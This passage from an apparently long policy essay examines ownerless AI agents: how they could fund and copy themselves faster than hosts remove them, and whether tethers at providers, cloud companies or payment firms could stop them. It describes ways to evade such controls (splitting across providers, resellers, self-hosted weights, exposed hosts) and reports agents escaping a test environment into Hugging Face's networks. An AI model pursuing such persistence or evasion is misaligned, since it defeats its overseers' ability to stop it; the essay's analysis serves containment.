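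Qu and colleagues accept that sustained self-sufficiency is too difficult for now, but they point out that an agent could survive on one narrow line of work or on occasional profits, and falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable.

An agent could also cover its running costs with gifts. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on X. If an agent cost a dollar an hour to run, that amount would keep it running for almost six years.

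### Replacing copies faster than others remove them

Money doesn't protect an agent that runs in only one place, because the host can switch off the server. To reach level 3, the agent also has to meet Qu and colleagues' persistence condition, λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning new copies start faster than other people take old ones down. For example, an agent that has ten copies and starts three more each week will have 62 after a year if hosts remove two a week, but none after ten weeks if they remove four a week.

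The persistence condition makes it harder to break even. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but each new copy of an agent costs about $24 a day to run at these prices, and copies that do the same work compete for the same customers. Ball expects this kind of competition to push the price of online odd jobs down to the point where an agent can barely pay for itself. Ball regards the running cost as the only limit on agents' spread that doesn't depend on human institutions.

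Outsiders can contain such an agent without finding every copy, but they have to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, possibly for years and across many hosting companies.

### How ownerless the real attempts were

**Truth Terminal** is the best-known agent that people have described as independent. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, launched it on X in 2024. Qu and colleagues call it an autonomous chatbot that manages its own social media account and wallet. But the philosopher Lazar (2024) reported in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that it could act only through Ayrey, who filtered out racist posts and chose which messages it answered. Ayrey gave a similar account in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, telling Agnew that he selected among the continuations the model produced.

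Truth Terminal didn't control its money either. Ayrey managed the wallet and promised to transfer it to a trust or something similar, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. By December 2024, any transfer needed approval from a council that included Ayrey, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*. The planned legal entity is still unfinished.

Truth Terminal's income came from admirers. Besides Andreessen's gift, fans sent it GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency that somebody had created around its posts. Lazar calculates that its holding of about 1.93 million tokens was worth $1 million on paper when the price reached 52 cents. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of another joke currency, Fartcoin, in a private deal intended to secure its future. The bot appears to be still running,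 with Ayrey deciding which of its replies to post.

Lazar also mentions that GOAT's price plunged when somebody took a spelling mistake as evidence that a human was writing the posts. Buyers were apparently paying partly for the idea that no human was in charge. This gives the people behind such projects a financial incentive to exaggerate their agents' independence, which is a good reason to check who holds the keys.

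**Spore.fun** came closer to giving agents control of their own money. Marvin Tong and Phala Network launched it in December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the experiment for four months. Each agent kept its keys in sealed hardware, issued its own cryptocurrency and used the proceeds to pay for computing. If the total value of its currency reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring. If not, it was supposed to destroy itself within a set time, for example 14 days. This limit was a kind of expiry, but speculators decided whether to extend it, and they had no responsibility for what the agent did.

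The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was left, with about $114,000 in its wallet. New agents were no longer appearing fast enough to replace those that failed, so the experiment did not meet the persistence condition, even though no authority was trying to shut it down. Traders and bots caused much of the early damage by buying up each new currency the moment it appeared. The developers had to keep writing new defences, and they had a kill switch that could end any agent. Hu and Fangting still described Spore.fun in the present tense in 2026, but gave no later count of survivors.

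**Automaton** is open-source software that Sigil Wen introduced in February 2026. Its project page, Conway Research's *automaton*, describes an agent that can copy and improve itself with "No human operator required". According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen wants the agent to manage its own wallet and earn enough to pay for its own existence. An automaton stops if it can't pay, so billing still limits it, but the payments can continue without an owner present.

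On the same project page, Wen reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud to house automatons. The owner of those servers could presumably switch them off, so any automaton that depended on them would be at level 2 at most. There seem to be no reliable figures for how much automatons have earned or how many are still running.

*Crypto x AI* points out that a wallet doesn't free an agent from human control while an operator can still shut down the model or the computers it needs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that AI agents can also use centralised financial systems, and have done so. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies agents that use blockchains and places those that fund themselves from their own revenue in one of the emptiest categories.

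None of these three projects clearly produced an agent that nobody could stop, but they may not be typical. Their builders gave interviews, published their code or helped researchers, and someone who released an agent anonymously would have good reason to avoid all of that.

### Why people want to release agents

Some builders want to make money from their agents. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent which can move between hosts and platforms is more profitable because no single company can end the business by suspending an account. But a builder has to stay connected to the agent to collect the profits. Copies of the agent might share a wallet with the builder, or keep their own wallets and send back part of their surplus. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do. Either arrangement leaves a payment trail that investigators might follow, and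 the shared wallet also lets the builder stop the agents by withdrawing the money.

Others object to the owner's control in principle. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants agents to be economic peers of humans and argues that they will remain tools as long as they depend on human intermediaries. Xu's list of problems to solve includes the impossibility of overseeing millions of agents by hand and the need for a human sponsor, which a tether would make compulsory.

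A more practical motive is to spare users from having to trust whoever launched the agent. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) examines agents built on tamper-resistant systems, which offer this. Someone who puts savings into a fund run by an agent might reasonably prefer that the agent's maker can't interfere. This is a better argument against letting an owner take the money than against a tether, because a tether can let an owner pause an agent without giving access to its wallet.

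Some of the people Ball met saw the release as performance art, and others were committed to the idea that computation can never be unsafe. Qu and colleagues add curiosity as a motive, comparing such releases to the early days of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web, which began as experiments. They also mention malice. People with these motives don't need the agent to make a profit, so they have less reason to keep any connection with it.

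### Why a tether rule does not bind them

Someone who wants an agent that no one can stop will leave out the tether, disable it if it is included by default, or automate its renewals.

The threat of punishment is also a weaker deterrent than usual. Qu and colleagues point out that legal liability works best against a clearly identifiable owner who remains accountable, and that people driven by ideology, curiosity or malice may accept the legal risk when a release is cheap. They conclude that regulation will reduce the number of compliant deployments without preventing anonymous ones. In their view, control by cloud companies and governments similarly "affects prevalence, not existence".

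But a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't affect some cases, and Qu and colleagues' distinction is compatible with a rule that greatly reduces the number of releases. A tether rule could do this in several ways, even if it didn't physically stop any determined operator.

### How the rule could still help

If agent software came with a tether by default, forgetfulness would no longer explain an agent that had run for a year without a renewal, because somebody would have had to remove the tether or choose software without one. American law already makes it an offence to knowingly possess a gun with its serial number removed, whatever the owner planned to do with it. Lawmakers could likewise make it an offence to launch an agent without a tether, and prosecutors could then act before the agent had hurt anyone. This depends on tethers being common, because an operator can plausibly claim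 not to have known about them while most agent software has none.

The rule would also support claims against the person who released an agent. Xu observes that nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it in any meaningful way, so a penalty can deter only if it falls on a person. Courts already look for a person to hold liable. Qu and colleagues recount that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide.

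Losing control of a program is not necessarily a defence. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended, and he couldn't stop it. It disrupted thousands of computers. A jury convicted him, and in 1991 an appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

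Such a case is harder when the agent keeps changing. Qu and colleagues warn that once an agent has produced offspring and altered its own strategies, its behaviour may have little to do with its original design. In an early example from Spore.fun, two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, received different messages on social media for about two weeks. When a developer then proposed letting the community help design their offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it.

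A tether rule would make fault easier to prove, because a claimant could show that the defendant launched the agent without the required safeguard and wouldn't have to explain the agent's later behavior. Courts would still have to decide how long a person remains responsible for an agent's descendants.

Hu and Fangting note that nobody is legally responsible for the harm that feral animals do. Without such a rule, if courts treated agents the same way, people could escape responsibility for an agent by releasing it. Full legal personhood for agents could have a similar effect by making the agent liable while its maker keeps the benefit. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest making an agent's own assets available for compensation while keeping some liability for anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it, especially if they left out a required safeguard.

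Liability is of little use if nobody can find the defendant or the defendant has no money. Investigators identified Morris within days, partly because a friend accidentally revealed his initials to a reporter. Someone who anonymously releases an agent with its own wallet might leave no such clue.

The rule is most likely to work on people who are only half committed to releasing an agent. Ayrey kept control of Truth Terminal's wallet and planned a legal entity for it. Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch. Wen published Automaton openly. People like these have reputations, investors or companies to protect, and if the law required a tether, most would probably add one or drop the project. Some would-be performance artists might hesitate too, because artists usually want credit for their work, and claiming it would mean admitting to the offence.

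Ball argues that banning self-sovereign agents altogether could make matters worse, because agents that can't work legally will turn to crime, much as drug prohibition enriched traffickers. Ball prefers to give them identities and let the law-abiding ones into the ordinary economy. A strict tether rule would be close to such a ban, since any agent without an owner would be breaking it. But Ball's account of running costs suggests that many agents shut out of legal work would run out of money. The rule would probably leave fewer ownerless agents, with a larger share of them criminal.

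### Why counts and harm can diverge

The number of ownerless agents could therefore fall a great deal while the harm they do hardly changes. In an example with invented numbers, operators forgot 950 of 1,000 ownerless agents and deliberately released the other 50. If a tether stops 90% of the forgotten agents and none of the released ones, 145 agents remain, and a regulator could truthfully report a fall of 85.5%.

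The effect on harm depends on how much more damage a released agent does than a forgotten one:

| Harm from one released agent, compared with one forgotten agent | Share of total harm the tether prevents |
|---|---|
| The same | 86% |
| 15 times as much | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 14% |
| 1,000 times as much | 2% |

Nobody knows the true ratio, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Somebody who releases an agent on purpose can choose its goal and prepare it to survive. An agent that has to earn money to keep running may also find that crime pays best. Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to steal or to exploit embarrassing information about people. Qu and colleagues think that even an agent released for harmless work could turn to spam or fraud if these brought in more money, although good alignment training would make this less likely. They also point to early malware and botnets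 (networks of hijacked computers), which seemed minor at first but had lasting effects.

The forgotten agents could also do more damage than people assume. One inside a company may still have access to financial records or customer data that an attacker could use. An agent released with only a wallet has no such access. So far, the people harmed by known released agents have mostly been speculators who lost money on joke currencies they chose to buy. A ratio of 1,000 would be hard to defend on present evidence, except for an agent built to do harm.

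The ratio could also matter less than growth. Forgotten agents don't normally copy themselves, so their number grows only as fast as people forget more of them. If the 50 released agents met both of Qu and colleagues' conditions and doubled in number every six months, there would be 800 of them after two years. The share of agents that were forgotten at the start would then be a poor measure of the problem two years later.

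Even a modest deterrent effect could be valuable. Suppose a released agent does 100 times as much harm as a forgotten one, and the rule deters 20 of the 50 releases. That would prevent more than twice as much harm as stopping the 855 forgotten agents, and the two effects together would prevent about 48% of the total. This probably overstates the benefit, because the people deterred are likely to be those whose agents would have done the least damage.

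## Model access: hosted models and self-hosted weights

An operator who refuses a tether can delete it from the agent's own software, but the agent still needs a model, and many operators buy access to one from a company. That company handles every call the agent makes to the model, so it can stop the agent by refusing the next call. Zhu and Wang's condition for effective revocation, that every use of a permission passes through its issuer, holds unusually well here because an agent can't save a model's answers to questions it hasn't asked yet, as it could save a credential. A tether at the model provider would also reach a hobbyist's single agent and the root of a hierarchy, which have no parent to send them heartbeats.

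### What a provider knows about its customers

A hosted model's provider has account details, payment information and traffic records that together can help identify who is behind an account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It linked the accounts of one company, DeepSeek, through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing, then traced them to particular researchers using data attached to the requests.

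It's harder for a provider to tell whether anybody is watching an agent. Steady traffic at all hours could come from a forgotten agent or from a shop's customer-service assistant that the staff check every morning, so the provider would have to ask the operator.

Some providers already verify customers' identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic requests this for certain capabilities and during what it calls routine integrity checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks on businesses and individuals, and lets each person verify only one account or organisation. That limit is apparently stricter than when OpenAI introduced the scheme in April 2025. At that time,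 one identity document could verify a new organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

These checks identify an accountable owner, but a tether also needs a deadline, and neither company's instructions set a date by which a verified customer must verify again. A customer who fails OpenAI's check also keeps the access they already had, so failing it wouldn't stop an agent that was already running. A provider could turn these checks into a tether by requesting a new selfie every 90 days and suspending the account if none arrived. Software shouldn't be able to take a live selfie for an absent owner, although convincing fake video may make that less certain.

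The renewal would have to apply to each agent's key, not just to the account. A company with 500 agents on one account will always have somebody who renews it, and that renewal would keep the finance manager's forgotten reconciliation running.

### Suspension in practice

Providers routinely suspend accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). In that earlier period, users filed about 52,000 appeals and won about 1,700, or one in 30. These figures are for accounts, not people or agents, and a single reseller can hold thousands of accounts. They don't show whether suspension has stopped any ownerless agent.

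Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the more serious cases of misuse that the company detected and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and influence operations. Revocation of this kind depends on noticing misuse, so it does little about an agent that breaks no rule. A forgotten agent that summarises the same newsletter every morning gives its provider no reason to investigate, and neither does a deliberately released agent until it does something wrong.

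Providers can also decide in advance who gets access. Newsday (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI temporarily restricted a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a select group of government-approved customers. A company that can do this can presumably also limit a model to customers who renew a tether.

It is less clear whether a provider would want to require a tether. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A tether would also inconvenience customers who had done nothing wrong, and some of their products would go down because an employee missed an email. The first provider to require one would probably lose business to those that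 didn't, so a tether at this level would probably need a law or an agreement among the large providers.

### Several providers, or a reseller

MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers so that none could see all of the agent's work. Ball expects this to happen on a larger scale, and writes in Hyperdimensional that a swarm could combine models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Claude, and spread itself over dozens of cloud providers.

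Splitting an agent's work among several providers weakens monitoring much more than it weakens a tether. If four providers each require a renewal every 90 days, the operator has to renew with all four, which is a small chore for someone who is present but won't get done if the operator has left or died. But if one of the four requires nothing, the agent can send all its calls there, so the requirement is only as strong as the most lenient provider whose model is good enough for the job.

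Resellers cause a different problem because the provider's customer is the reseller, not the agent's operator. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it found that the three Chinese companies had bought access through commercial proxy services. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. A reseller like this would routinely renew tethers for every customer, including those who had vanished.

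Limiting each person to one account would make it more expensive to resell access through many accounts. Suppose a borrowed identity costs $20 and the provider requires a new selfie every 90 days. A network of 20,000 accounts would then pay up to $400,000 a quarter, which might put it out of business. A person who releases one agent would pay $20. The $20 price is invented, but at any price the burden would fall mainly on large resellers.

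A lone agent is also harder to spot. The three campaigns stood out partly because of their volume, which together exceeded 16 million exchanges, many nearly identical. An agent that calls the model once a minute makes about 43,000 calls a month, which could easily be a small business's traffic. Anthropic now shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. This should help them recognise a network that works across several companies, but it probably won't help them spot a single quiet agent.

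### When there is no provider

With self-hosted weights, the operator downloads a model and runs it on hardware they own or rent, so there is no model company to ask for a renewal. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring and banning users both require control over access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses that control permanently, because anybody can copy them and pass them on.

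Ball recounts an incident that shows the value of keeping that control. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human approval. But the weights never left OpenAI's computers, so if everything else had failed, someone could have physically cut the power to the machines.

A developer also cannot build a lasting tether into weights it publishes. The developer could train the model to refuse to work without proof of a recent renewal, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse this kind of training easily.

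Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them and sell access. Those companies can suspend customers and could require a tether. But any company with enough hardware can offer the same model, so it may have dozens of sellers in different countries, while a closed model is available only from its maker and a few cloud partners. An operator who wants to avoid a tether may only have to find one seller that doesn't require one.

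### How far behind the open models are

An operator who refuses a provider's tether gives up the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model now scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

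The gap changes from week to week. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

In cybersecurity the open models are further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compares models on a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking and related skills. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, against 171 for the two leading closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of them come from only a few tests. AISI had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through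 most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Index scores may overstate how capable the open models are. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as drafting short research articles, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work. An operator who expects an open model to match September's best closed model might be disappointed.

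A lag of three months, or even seven, matters little for many purposes. An agent that posts abuse about somebody, like the bot in Zittrain's example, gains almost nothing from a newer model. The lag matters more for an agent that breaks into networks, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix the weaknesses it would exploit.

### What self-hosting costs

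The strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much harder to run than to download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far too much for a single consumer graphics card (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights alone would fill ten chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, a 30-day month (720 hours) would cost 16 × $3 × 720, or $34,560. At $2 it would cost $23,040, and at $5, $57,600.

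Buying access to the same model is far cheaper for a single agent. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model reads and $10 per million it writes. An agent that reads a million tokens an hour and writes 50,000 would cost $2.50 an hour, or $1,800 a month. Renting the hardware would be cheaper only for an operator with about 20 or more such agents, provided the two servers could keep up with them. A single agent on rented hardware would have to earn $48 an hour for the chips alone to meet Qu and colleagues' break-even condition.

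A smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, compresses to about seven gigabytes and runs on a gaming computer. If the computer draws 300 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it nonstop costs about $32 a month in electricity.

| How the operator runs the model | Approximate monthly cost | Who could require a tether |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot, one agent | $1,800 | Moonshot |
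| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 16 rented chips | $34,560 | The company that rents out the chips |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 16 owned chips | $2,160 for electricity, after several hundred thousand dollars for the hardware | No model or computing company |
| A 14-billion-parameter model on a home computer | $32 for electricity | No model or computing company |

The figure in the third row assumes the servers draw 20 kilowatts, close to the limit of an ordinary British house's electricity supply. The 93-day gap applies to the first three rows. Models that fit on a home computer are considerably weaker, so an operator who refuses every outside check must choose between a large expense and a much less capable agent. That choice will get easier as small models improve.

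### Machines that nobody manages

Many people already run models themselves. *Silent Brothers* describes a search by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys for computers running Ollama, a free program that runs open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries that strangers could reach. China had the largest share, a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

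Most of these hosts were online only briefly or intermittently. The scans found 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings. A group of 5,000 was online 87% of the time on average. Almost half of all hosts advertised tool-calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. This is most of what a model needs to drive an agent. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the typical host resembles the last row of the table much more than the second.

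Like Censys's count of OpenClaw installations, the scan can't show whether an owner is paying attention. It also counted model servers rather than agents, and missed every host whose owner had kept the default setting. If the researchers identified hosts by IP address, they may have counted some home computers several times, because those addresses often change. The number of ownerless agents on self-hosted models could therefore be very small or very large.

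The scan is better evidence about what outsiders could do if they found such an agent. Between 16% and 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, could not be classified even by the kind of network they were on, and SentinelLABS concludes that security teams often can't identify who is responsible. A cloud company can switch off a machine in its own data centre, but often nobody has a contractual right to switch off a computer in somebody's home. Strangers can also use an exposed host at its owner's expense, so an agent might run on a model that its operator neither pays for nor hosts.

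### Rented computing as the remaining chokepoint

Few people own the 16 data-centre chips needed to run the strongest open model, so most operators who want to use it will have to rent them. The rental company could then act as the verifier in place of the model provider. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech online but thinks people probably shouldn't be able to hold an anonymous Amazon cloud account with access to large-scale computing.

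In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines, which would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. A year later President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and by the middle of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule. Until such a rule takes effect, American cloud companies mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check their customers.

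Even if the proposed rule had taken effect, it would have identified customers without tethering agents to them. It was meant to catch foreign hackers and reveal who was training large models, so it would have required little of an American who wanted to release an agent, and it didn't require customers to confirm that they were still monitoring what they had started. Lawmakers could require that confirmation periodically. This would be a modest burden for large rentals, since a customer who pays $35,000 a month probably has someone who checks the bill.

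A large cloud company, like the hosts that hobbyists use, often doesn't know what its customers run, so it would have to require renewals from every customer above a certain size. A threshold low enough to catch a 14-billion-parameter model would also cover an enormous number of ordinary customers, and a higher one would miss small agents. Operators could also split a large job among several companies or rent from one in a country without the rule.

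If the operator owns the machine, there is no rental contract to suspend and no host to ask for a renewal. The electricity company and the internet provider still send bills, but they cannot tell that a computer in the house is running an agent, and cutting off the house would be a drastic way to stop it.

### Would limits on open weights help?

Governments could try to keep operators dependent on providers by restricting the publication of weights. The main argument for doing so is the risk of hacking. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. AISI calls the release of a model with dangerous abilities a persistent and irreversible risk, because nobody can recall the copies.

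Some developers have voluntarily taken precautions before releasing weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). These measures may make an agent that runs on the released weights less dangerous, but they don't make it easier to stop.

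On the other side, AISI lists benefits of open weights. Organisations can keep their data private and adapt a model to their own work, nobody can withdraw the model from them, and some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. Ball argues that agents without owners are inevitable, so no regulation, including a ban on open weights, will solve the problem. Ball thinks it plausible that people should want more open-weight models as the best means of defence.

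The evidence on defence is mixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the question after a month that people called "Black October" because so many critical software flaws came to light. Lambert still took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were rushing to fix things. But defenders who can buy a better closed model don't need open weights. The lag that AISI measured gives defenders time to prepare, and a longer lag would give them more. Ball's argument is stronger for defenders who can't buy the closed models, such as those in countries where the makers don't sell them.

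Ball is probably right that a ban wouldn't prevent ownerless agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public and good enough to run many of them. A ban in the United States alone would hardly change the options of an operator who refuses a tether, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and would still be 93 days behind. Even if Chinese companies stopped publishing too, copies of Kimi would still circulate, and it would remain the best open-weight model until an American one passed its score.

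A ban that every country enforced would work slowly, because the weights already in circulation would remain. After a year, the best model available to an operator who refused a tether would be about 15 months out of date by Raschka's measure. That would seriously handicap an agent that has to get past up-to-date defences or compete with newer agents for paid work, but it would make little difference to one that only has to send the same harassing messages as before.

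## Payments: what Tornado Cash shows about refusing ownerless software

When an operator runs an open model on their own computer, no model provider or hosting company can insist on a tether. But the agent may still have to pay for things, and the companies that move money could refuse to serve it. The closest real test of such a refusal involves Tornado Cash, a program that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. Nobody owns its core or can switch it off, though it isn't an AI agent and makes no decisions. In August 2022 the United States prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

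### A program that nobody controls

Ethereum, the blockchain where Tornado Cash is mainly used, publishes every payment with the sending and receiving addresses. Anyone who connects an address to a person can see that person's past payments. Tornado Cash hides the link between two addresses by pooling deposits. A user pays a fixed amount, such as one ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool and receives a secret code, which can later be used to withdraw one ether to a different address. Because all deposits in a pool are the same size, an observer can't easily tell whose money is being withdrawn. A blind guess has one chance in 1,000 of being right if the pool holds 1,000 people's deposits, but is certain to be right if it holds only one person's.

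The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run whenever a user sends them a transaction. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts their history. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others uploaded the program in 2019 and could at first update the pools. In 2020 these developers, whose names were known, deliberately gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, and nobody can regain it.

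Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), a law firm note, points out that the code can run without maintenance from its developers. There are also no bills for keeping it running, because each user pays the network's fee for their own transaction and the network keeps the program available.

Some users had good reasons for wanting privacy. One of the people who later sued the government had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had learned that somebody had linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Thieves, including the Lazarus Group, which hacks for North Korea, also used the pools.

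### Sanctions, refusals and court cases

On 8 August 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury blocked Tornado Cash's property and prohibited Americans from transactions involving it (*U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash*, 2022). According to Crowell's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), this was the first time the Treasury had sanctioned a software protocol that wasn't an entity. The Treasury said it acted because criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The three thefts it listed add up to about $559 million, so the larger figure probably includes a lot of lawful money.

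Companies reacted within days. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts, though it restored the code in September after the Treasury clarified that Americans could still publish it. Infura and Alchemy, which carry requests from wallets and websites to Ethereum, blocked requests to the program. Circle froze about $75,000 of its digital dollar, USDC, at the sanctioned addresses. Tether, which issues a larger digital dollar, USDT, declined to freeze anything without a request from law enforcement, but it started freezing sanctioned addresses voluntarily in December 2023.

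Six users sued the Treasury. A federal trial court ruled against them in August 2023, but the appeals court reversed the decision on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others from what they own. He concluded that the pools aren't property because nobody can exclude anyone from them. The Treasury had argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as a patent holder profits from a patent. The court replied that the fees came from separate contracts that people could still change, which its ruling did not cover. It also suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law.

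The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025 and said it was exercising its discretion. The following month, the trial court declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them again.

Prosecutors pursued the developers separately. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors later sought an October 2026 retrial. Sealing the pools didn't protect Storm from prosecution, partly because the developers kept running a website and other services around them.

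Two weeks after the verdict, however, a senior Justice Department official said prosecutors would not bring new charges of the same licensing offence over truly decentralised software that gives no third party control of users' money. This policy could encourage developers to give up control earlier and more completely.

The appeals court's reasoning would protect few ownerless agents, because it depended on the fact that nobody can own the pools. Although an abandoned agent has no owner, a person can own and change its server, its accounts and the files that make it up. But the sanctions law requires a foreign interest, so it would be a poor tool against an agent that an American released in the United States.

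### How far use fell

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity in the four main ether pools before and after the sanctions, using records from January 2020 to December 2023. Transactions fell by 72%:

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
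| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

These counts have no comparison group, and cryptocurrency markets were slumping in 2022, so some of the decline might have happened without the sanctions. But the timing suggests that the sanctions caused much of it. TORN, a token whose holders can vote on the parts of Tornado Cash that people can still change, lost 60% of its value within a few days of the announcement.

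It's harder to tell how much of the fall came from the refusals. Brownworth and colleagues list as likely causes the missing websites and the exchanges that blocked sanctioned addresses, but many Americans presumably stopped using Tornado Cash because they were afraid of breaking the law. That fear would have little effect on an agent's operator who had already decided to break the law.

The amount of money in the pools recovered better than the number of transactions. After an initial rush of withdrawals, the balances climbed, and three of the four pools held more on average after the sanctions than before. But the pool for deposits of 100 ether held about 4,300 ether less, and the four pools together held about 2,000 ether less. The earlier average is also fairly easy to exceed, because it includes a time when the pools were almost new. Still, the recovery mattered to the people who kept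 using the pools, because a withdrawal is easier to hide among many deposits.

Tornado Cash is still in use. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reported in November that the thief had begun moving tens of millions of dollars through the program. *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning* (Harrison, 2026) reported that it held just over $460 million in early December. By then the sanctions had been over for 20 months, so these figures show that the program survived them but don't show how it would have fared if they had continued.

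### One willing processor was enough

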